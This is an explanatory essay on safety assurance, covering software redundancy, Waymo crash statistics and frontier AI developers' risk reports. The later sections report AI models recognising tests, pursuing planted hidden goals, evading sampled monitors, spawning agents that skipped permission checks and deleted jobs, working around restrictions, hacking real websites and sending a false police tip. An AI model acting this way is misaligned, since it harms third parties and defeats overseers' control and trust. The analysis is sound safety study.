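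The most prominent critic was Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed the method of running several versions and taking a vote. He and his colleagues objected that the students' process was not disciplined enough and that the acceptance tests were too weak. Better testing might have removed many of the shared errors, so the factor of ten should not be applied directly to professional flight software. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not claimed that multiple versions were useless. A later experiment, with 20 versions of an aerospace program from four universities, also found dependent failures.

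Their data show that voting helps. On average, a single version failed in about 700 cases per million. In an average group of three, at least two failed together in about 37 cases per million, so a majority vote would have been about 19 times as reliable. If the failures had been independent, at least two would have failed together in only about one case per million, an improvement of more than 600 times over a single version. A developer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated how much safety the extra versions provided.

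Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two versions of a program could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. This is a reason to give a runway detector a backup with a different kind of sensor. A second network trained on the same images would probably do poorly on many of the same scenes.

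### Shared failures among alignment methods

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Many researchers expect no single method to be reliable enough, so they propose using several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) points out that this works only if the methods fail in different conditions. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases.

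Dung and Mai compared seven methods under seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the cost of safety.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- A system learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in many others.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
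- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way.

The table counts the conditions that they mark as a problem for each method.

| Method | How it works | Problem | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable system | 6 | 0 |
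| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and change internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger one learns from the results | 2 | 0 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest to adopt, but they share five of the seven problems, so combining them may protect much less than their separate success rates suggest. Debate and representation engineering are a better combination because, by these ratings, at least one of them withstands each condition except dangerous generalisation, which threatens every method but Scientist AI. The two methods with the fewest other problems, Scientist AI and iterated amplification,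 are costly enough that companies may not use them.

Dung and Mai based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and they call their analysis exploratory. Their discussion is less favourable to two methods than their table. In it, they treat extreme ability as a problem for Scientist AI and suggest that deception and cooperation between AIs could affect iterated amplification. Two methods can also share a weakness without failing in the same cases. If deception sometimes defeats both, one may still catch a deceptive system that the other misses.

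They also leave out monitoring after training, which is the closest equivalent to a run-time monitor on an aircraft. Developers could measure its overlap with other safeguards as Knight and Leveson did, by running all of them on the same dangerous cases and counting those that every safeguard misses. The result would apply only to dangers that someone had thought to include.

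## Driverless cars: confidence from miles driven

Aviation regulators want evidence about a neural network before it flies with passengers, but driverless taxis already carry passengers, so researchers can count how often they crash. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American service. Its cars depend heavily on neural networks, and nobody has a complete specification of good driving to check them against. Their crash record is therefore one of the best tests of whether experience can make up for a missing specification.

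### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets the airliner target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A laboratory running 1,000 copies of the program day and night would need 114 years to accumulate that many hours and, by the rule of three, about 340 years without a failure to have 95% confidence that the software meets the target.

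Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to use a reliability growth model, which tracks how the time between failures lengthens as engineers fix faults and projects the trend forward. This also requires far too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates. That works only if the programs fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson's experiment had already contradicted.

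Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after a run without failures. Suppose a person knows nothing else about a program and treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is:

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of getting through the next 10 hours but only a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. Its chance of lasting a billion more hours is about one in a million. So anyone who believes, after a test of feasible length, that the program fails only once per billion hours must have had strong reasons to believe it beforehand.

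### How many miles would be enough

Driverless cars have an easier safety target than airliners' computers, because human drivers kill people much more often than those computers do. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 3.7 million hours of driving.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. With the human death rate, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives the number of miles, n, needed for 95% confidence:

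n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years, and that assumes nobody dies. The table shows how much further the cars would have to drive to answer harder questions, all with 95% confidence.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
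| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Measuring injury rates takes far fewer miles than measuring death rates because injuries happen about 70 times as often.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but mostly as a taxi service, so passengers and other road users bore the risk while the evidence accumulated.

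### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo publishes its crash data with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The crash counts below are approximate because they come from the company's rounded totals and percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% fewer |
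| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The biggest improvement was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles fell by 96%. Rear-end collisions fell by only 48%, and they account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The human estimate takes several steps:

1. Waymo's researchers take police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
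2. They raise the number of injury crashes, because about 32% never reach the police. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal regulator.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
4. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, since both drivers' miles are in the total.

The second step has the largest effect on the headline figure, an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large.

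Waymo's employees developed this method in peer-reviewed papers. The 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, one of the four cities studied. In the company's newer data, Waymo had 84% fewer injury crashes there, but the two studies measure different things over different periods.

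### Objections to the comparison

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A careful driver in a new car is therefore safer than the benchmark. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. However, its study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re does include a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than cars of all ages and 90% fewer than cars from the 2018–2021 model years.

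Waymo's taxis also drive some of their miles empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The company replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags opened fell by the same 82%. This is a good answer, although it does not measure how much the empty miles contribute to the drop in injuries.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, points out that Waymo's total mileage is tiny compared with the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. This objection is strong for deaths but weak for injuries. The precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes the smaller group has had, and 180 injury crashes are plenty when the benchmark is more than 1,000.

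The record also covers a limited range of driving. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. None of the cities in the data gets much snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. Within those limits, Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly steady between cities, ranging from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. This suggests that experience in one warm city is useful evidence about another.

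### What the data show about deaths

At the US average rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even without any deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum, and Waymo has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco, killing one person. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes fatal crashes in which one of the drivers was not at fault.

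Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths statistically. It reports them together with serious injuries, and that category had only three crashes. With so few crashes, the true reduction there could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exact. Waymo may also have missed some cases, because it needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious.

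A large drop in serious injuries makes a rise in deaths unlikely, but it is indirect evidence. The link between injuries and deaths comes from crashes of human-driven cars, and a learned system could have a rare fault that is unusually deadly.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results show that the software avoids many human mistakes, but they give no information about mistakes that only the software would make.

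### Failures that the average did not reveal

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), describes the first 13 cases. Waymo attributed them to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It updated the software in June, but the problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more cars entered closed lanes days after a further update.

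| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving resumes on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more cases of cars entering closed lanes |
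| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

On 6 November another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too.

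The company says that none of the autumn entries into closed lanes caused a collision or an injury. Even if they had, the 82% figure would not have changed, because the comparison leaves out freeways. The figure was accurate for ordinary streets but did not measure the danger to a road crew on Highway 101.

The first 13 entries date from just three days, which is also a statistical problem. Every car runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too, just as one input could disable all four of the Shuttle's primary computers. Calculations like Kalra and Paddock's treat each mile as a separate trial. If failures come in clusters, the miles provide less information than the same number of separate trials would.

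On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which for driverless cars usually mean software changes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that both appeared to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and the remedy was to stop using freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and it still had no fix at the end of November.

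Earlier recalls involved other unusual situations. NHTSA (2026) describes software that could slow a car and then drive it into standing water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that could stop for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo said it had corrected the school-bus problem in November 2025. Most of the incidents the regulator knew of had happened since then, so a year later it opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

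Construction zones are off-nominal cases for a car. When IBM's programmers found an error in the Shuttle's code, they could search the code for others like it, but engineers who retrain a neural network have to test whether the new version handles construction zones in general or only those that resemble its training examples.

### Why new software and new roads weaken old evidence

In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo changes both, and its published results combine all the software versions it has used without a driver, because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group.

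Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over that distance, and cars at Waymo's average rate would have about 16. Six weeks is enough to show that a new version still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But even if nobody dies in those 24 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. Evidence about deaths has to come from older versions, so its strength depends on how well one can argue that the update did not make the cars less safe.

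The same problem arises when the cars move to new roads. The miles on city streets were good evidence of skills that freeways also require, such as keeping a safe distance, but poor evidence of how the cars would handle closed ramps and lanes at freeway speed. This is much as Ariane 4's flights were poor evidence of how the same software would handle Ariane 5's trajectory.

### Combining a prior with failure-free miles

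A developer usually has other evidence too, such as simulations, design reviews and the record of earlier versions. Bayesian inference combines this evidence, expressed as a prior, with the miles driven. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail.

Littlewood, Strigini and several colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The developer states only the part of the prior that it can defend, and the method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits. For example:

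1. The claim is that the death rate is no higher than the human rate, p, of 1.09 per 100 million miles.
2. Before any driving, the developer is 90% confident that the rate is no higher than a stricter target, q, one tenth of p.
3. The method places that whole 90% exactly at q, the highest rate it allows, where a clean record is least likely.
4. It places the other 10% just above p. Of all the unacceptable rates, this is the one most likely to produce a clean record.

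After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least:

0.9e^(−qn) / (0.9e^(−qn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

This confidence reaches 95% after about 76 million miles. A developer that starts with 50% confidence needs about 300 million miles to reach the same level. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is not directly comparable, because it is based on a classical confidence level, which is not the probability that a claim is true.

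The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, and a developer that overstates the prior will be too confident in the claim. If the justified prior was 50% rather than 90%, the same 76 million miles support only 68% confidence. A reference class such as the Shuttle would help in setting the prior, since its managers' estimate of the risk was thousands of times too low. A single death would also cut the odds in favour of the claim at least tenfold, because a death is ten times as likely at p as at q.

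The stricter target is necessary because a developer that is 90% confident only that its cars match human drivers will, in the worst case, stay at 90% however far they drive. The remaining 10% is the chance that the cars are worse than human drivers, and their rate could be so close to the human rate that no feasible number of miles would rule it out.

### Which AI risks this method can measure

Miles driven are convincing evidence about injuries because crashes happen often enough to count, each one harms a limited number of people, and the law requires companies to report them. A regulator can let the service grow and stop it if the results are bad, as California did on its freeways. Other AI failures meet these conditions to different degrees.

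| Failure | Frequent enough to count? | Limited harm each time? | Easy to observe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car injures someone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A coding tool leaves a security flaw in a program | Yes | Not always | Often only after an attack |
| An AI system helps someone make a biological weapon | No | No | Perhaps only after an attack |
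| An AI system behaves well only when it expects people to check | Unknown | Not necessarily | No |

For the first two kinds of failure, a developer could publish failure rates beside a human benchmark, as Waymo does. But a clean record is weak evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened. Without other evidence, ten years without one would leave a 95% upper bound of about 26% on its annual probability. Developers also can't wait for more data if the first failure could kill millions of people.

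AI developers can count milder warning signs instead of catastrophes, as Waymo uses serious injuries to judge the risk of deaths. Police records show roughly how many serious injuries occur for each road death. Nobody has a similar ratio of warning signs to AI catastrophes, so fewer warning signs would be encouraging but would not show how much risk remains.

Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure. People who want a dangerous answer from an AI system will keep rewording the question until something works, whereas road closures are not designed to exploit weak points in a car's software. A system that behaves differently when it detects signs of a check would also produce a clean record in the trials that people can count.

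## Frontier AI developers' risk reports

Some AI risks are too rare or too well hidden to measure by counting incidents, as researchers do with car crashes. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, instead publish arguments that these risks are acceptable. The most detailed arguments are close to safety cases, and a few are now old enough to compare with later events.

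### What developers claim and what evidence they give

A developer may claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards keep people from misusing it, or that it is unlikely to cause serious harm on its own initiative. In its release document for the model Fable 5, for example, Anthropic wrote that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It based this on attempts by its own staff and outsiders to break them. Developers mainly use five kinds of evidence:

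| Evidence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Testers give the model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a network | The model may be able to do more than the testers manage to draw out |
| Behavioural tests | Testers invent situations in which the model could cheat or cause harm | The model may recognise the test |
| Audits | Investigators look for a hidden problem without knowing what it is | A failed search does not show that there was nothing to find |
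| Examination of internals | Researchers look inside the network for patterns linked to ideas such as deception | A pattern may not mean what the researchers think |
| Monitoring | Another AI reads records of the model's work | It may read only a small share of them |

Capability tests have become less useful as models have improved, because once a model passes nearly every task, a stronger one can hardly score higher. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", which made the company less confident than before.

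Anthropic began publishing complete risk arguments in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes rules for regular Risk Reports and their external review. The company published the first report in February 2026 and the second, 186 pages long, on 14 August.

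### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report

The August report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Its most formal argument concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model reasons or acts in ways its developers would reject. Anthropic considers the danger that a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with them and make a later catastrophe more likely. It might falsify safety research, for instance. The argument runs as follows:

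1. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe and argues that they cover the danger well enough. Two involve holding back or sabotaging safety research, and two involve hiding code or training data that would help future misaligned models. In another two, the model copies itself elsewhere or keeps running unnoticed inside the company. The last two involve undermining other AI developers or governments.
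2. It rates the risk from deliberately planted misalignment as low, because planting it unnoticed would be hard and few people would want to.
3. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against oversight without leaving evidence.
4. It divides the remaining misalignment into kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular ones.
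5. For each kind, it breaks the risk into three factors and argues that at least one of them is small.

The factors in the last step are:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
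| Unknown, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low, for chance and harm combined | Included in the previous column | Low |

These ratings are words rather than probabilities. One reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, and readers can't multiply "low" by "somewhat low" to get a combined probability. Readers could compare NASA's numerical estimates for the Shuttle with its flight record, but no such record could show that a rating of "low" was wrong.

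Anthropic thought its argument supported an overall risk rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis by the security blog ai.rud.is, attributes this mainly to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute removed the usual safeguards, gave several models internet access and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets without being told to. One model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change.

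Raising the rating informally adds the kind of margin that NASA's analysts suggested for unknown risk, although the difference between one verbal rating and the next has no stated size. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and points out that it was unavoidable, because Anthropic had already rated planted misalignment as low and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

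### The parts that carry most of the weight

Much of the argument depends on the claim about covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one did. The company treats the lack of evidence of severe misalignment as a sign that there is none, which is reasonable only if a misaligned model would leave evidence.

Its support comes mainly from tests in which models were bad at reasoning silently, keeping their plans out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. These abilities can change with each new model. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company called this weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

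Mowshowitz also objects to the "somewhat low" rating for misalignment that is unknown and appears in many situations. If such a problem exists, the company's tests and monitors have already missed it, so they are less likely than usual to prevent the harm. The objection is sound, and shared failures weaken backups on aircraft in the same way.

Like the Shuttle's risk assessments, which counted omitted hazards as zero, Anthropic's list of pathways is incomplete. It covers intentional harm by a model but not honest mistakes or careless work. Offensive hacking also has no chapter or rating of its own, although according to ai.rud.is it is the biggest driver of changes in the report. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had already thought about how to deal with all eight pathways, so its success with those is poor evidence about dangers it has not thought of.

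Anthropic also argues that a model bent on serious harm would probably have to try many times, and that its monitors would catch at least one attempt. Two AI monitors read samples of the company's internal traffic. If they read a share c of it, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance that they read at least one is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − c)

The table applies this formula to the shares listed by ai.rud.is.

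| Internal traffic | Share read | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and output from common agent software | 100% | 1 |
| Important actions by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that the monitor recognises every harmful attempt it reads, which is optimistic, and that it samples attempts independently. The monitor may have several chances to catch an attempt during a long task, since one attempt can involve many actions. The argument is therefore strong for the first two rows and weak for the last two.

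Anthropic did not monitor some work at all. An employee whose AI use it did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learned of these agents only from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs but made a mistake, though it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

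### Why a general-purpose model has no checkable specification

Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave. The best known is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the spec, faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people want. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

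NASA asks for requirements that testers can measure one by one, but a model's values are hard to test this way. Suppose a user tells a model to delete old files, and one of them appears to be the only copy of a contract. Two careful reviewers could read the same five values and disagree about whether the model should delete the file, keep it or ask. Testers can have people or other models grade the answers, but that measures agreement with the graders. Testers also can't list every situation in which the model will need judgement, so they can't tell how much of the specification their tests have covered.

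More rules would make a model easier to check but not necessarily safer. The Ariane 5 supplier followed its requirements, and the rocket was lost because those requirements left out the rocket's trajectory. A model with good judgement might handle a case that no rule-writer foresaw. OpenAI still sets some firm boundaries, which testers can treat more like ordinary requirements, although people can try to get past them in countless ways.

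Anthropic's definition of misalignment is sensible but has the same difficulty. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the definition depends on what "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would find objectionable. Testers cannot apply that standard directly, and full understanding may require tools that do not yet exist for reading a model's internals.

### When a model recognises a test

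Behavioural tests resemble real use only if the model can't tell them from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic's view that its evaluation processes would not be rigorous enough for more capable future models.

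Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose 10% of comparable models have a dangerous flaw, and a test catches 80% of the flawed models and passes every sound one. A pass then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2.2%. Now suppose a flawed model detects the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 8% of flawed models, and a pass lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 9.3%.

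Researchers can partly get around test recognition by making tests more realistic, examining a model's internals for signs that it suspects a test, or watching how it behaves in real work. Mowshowitz finds the evidence from internals somewhat reassuring, but argues that test recognition is most harmful in the case that matters, when a model is dangerously misaligned.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During 2026, a faulty set-up connected several of Anthropic's models to the open internet in hacking exercises, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter from the Office of US Representative Casar, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then convinced itself that they were simulated and published the package. Its behaviour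 in the exercise was therefore poor evidence of what it would do if it knew the stakes were real, and in this case the mistake led to an attack rather than good behaviour.

### How often audits find planted flaws

Researchers can test how well an audit works by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether people who don't know what it is can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. During training, a scoring program called a reward model rates a model's answers. The researchers gave their model invented documents describing errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors for higher scores. It also exploited some errors it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general goal and not just a set of habits.

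Four teams investigated the model, and the three with access to its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate, so the result is weak evidence about audits in general. The difference in access may be more informative, because outside auditors often have no more access than the fourth team had.

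Automated auditors are cheaper and can repeat the search many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave the same puzzle to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many separate investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of flaws in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The auditor found behaviours more easily in models trained on documents about them than in models trained on examples of them. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the auditor.

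These rates are not directly comparable with IBM's record of finding 98% of known errors in the Shuttle's software before release. IBM's total left out errors that nobody ever found, whereas researchers who plant flaws know how many there are. But auditors in an experiment have good reason to suspect that something is wrong, and a flaw that develops by itself during training may be easier or harder to find than a planted one. The results still rule out treating a clean audit as near-proof that a model has no hidden flaw, at least when the auditor has little access or makes only one attempt.

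In April 2026 Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected a version of Mythos Preview that consistently pursued harmful goals of its own. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in a post. Redwood also thinks, judging from priors, that models at that level of capability are unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If Redwood is right, most of the justified confidence in Mythos Preview came from its limited abilities rather than the audit, and that confidence will shrink as models become more capable.

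### How independent the outside reviews are

The main outside reviewer of these reports is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

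Like NASA's independent verifiers, METR has its own management, but the developer controls METR's access to evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

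Anthropic gave METR much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including internal data and interviews with staff. To avoid helping competitors, it then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe where the removals mattered. Readers have better reason to trust these conclusions than Anthropic's own, but they can't check the reasoning behind them.

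Other developers have also accepted outside review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The August claim about faster research

Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of 2 is a threshold in the company's policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

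According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

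METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so the later finding did not prove it false. But the statement was misleading because it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was.

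METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. The August report covered July, three months earlier, so this estimate can't settle whether the company was right.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact speed-up was hard to determine. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

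### Unnoticed actions on real websites

The faulty hacking exercises began in April 2026, and Anthropic did not notice for about three months. It started checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs.

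*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. The company had found no case of a model breaking out of its own test software to reach outside systems.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported further cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website, and the company took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

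These events weaken the argument that monitors would catch repeated misbehaviour in time for staff to stop it. The hacking exercises gave the monitors many chances over three months, but another company's announcement prompted the search. The events don't contradict the August rating, which concerned catastrophes, or the statement of 31 August, which covered only breakouts from the company's own test software.

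### The missing bioweapon filters

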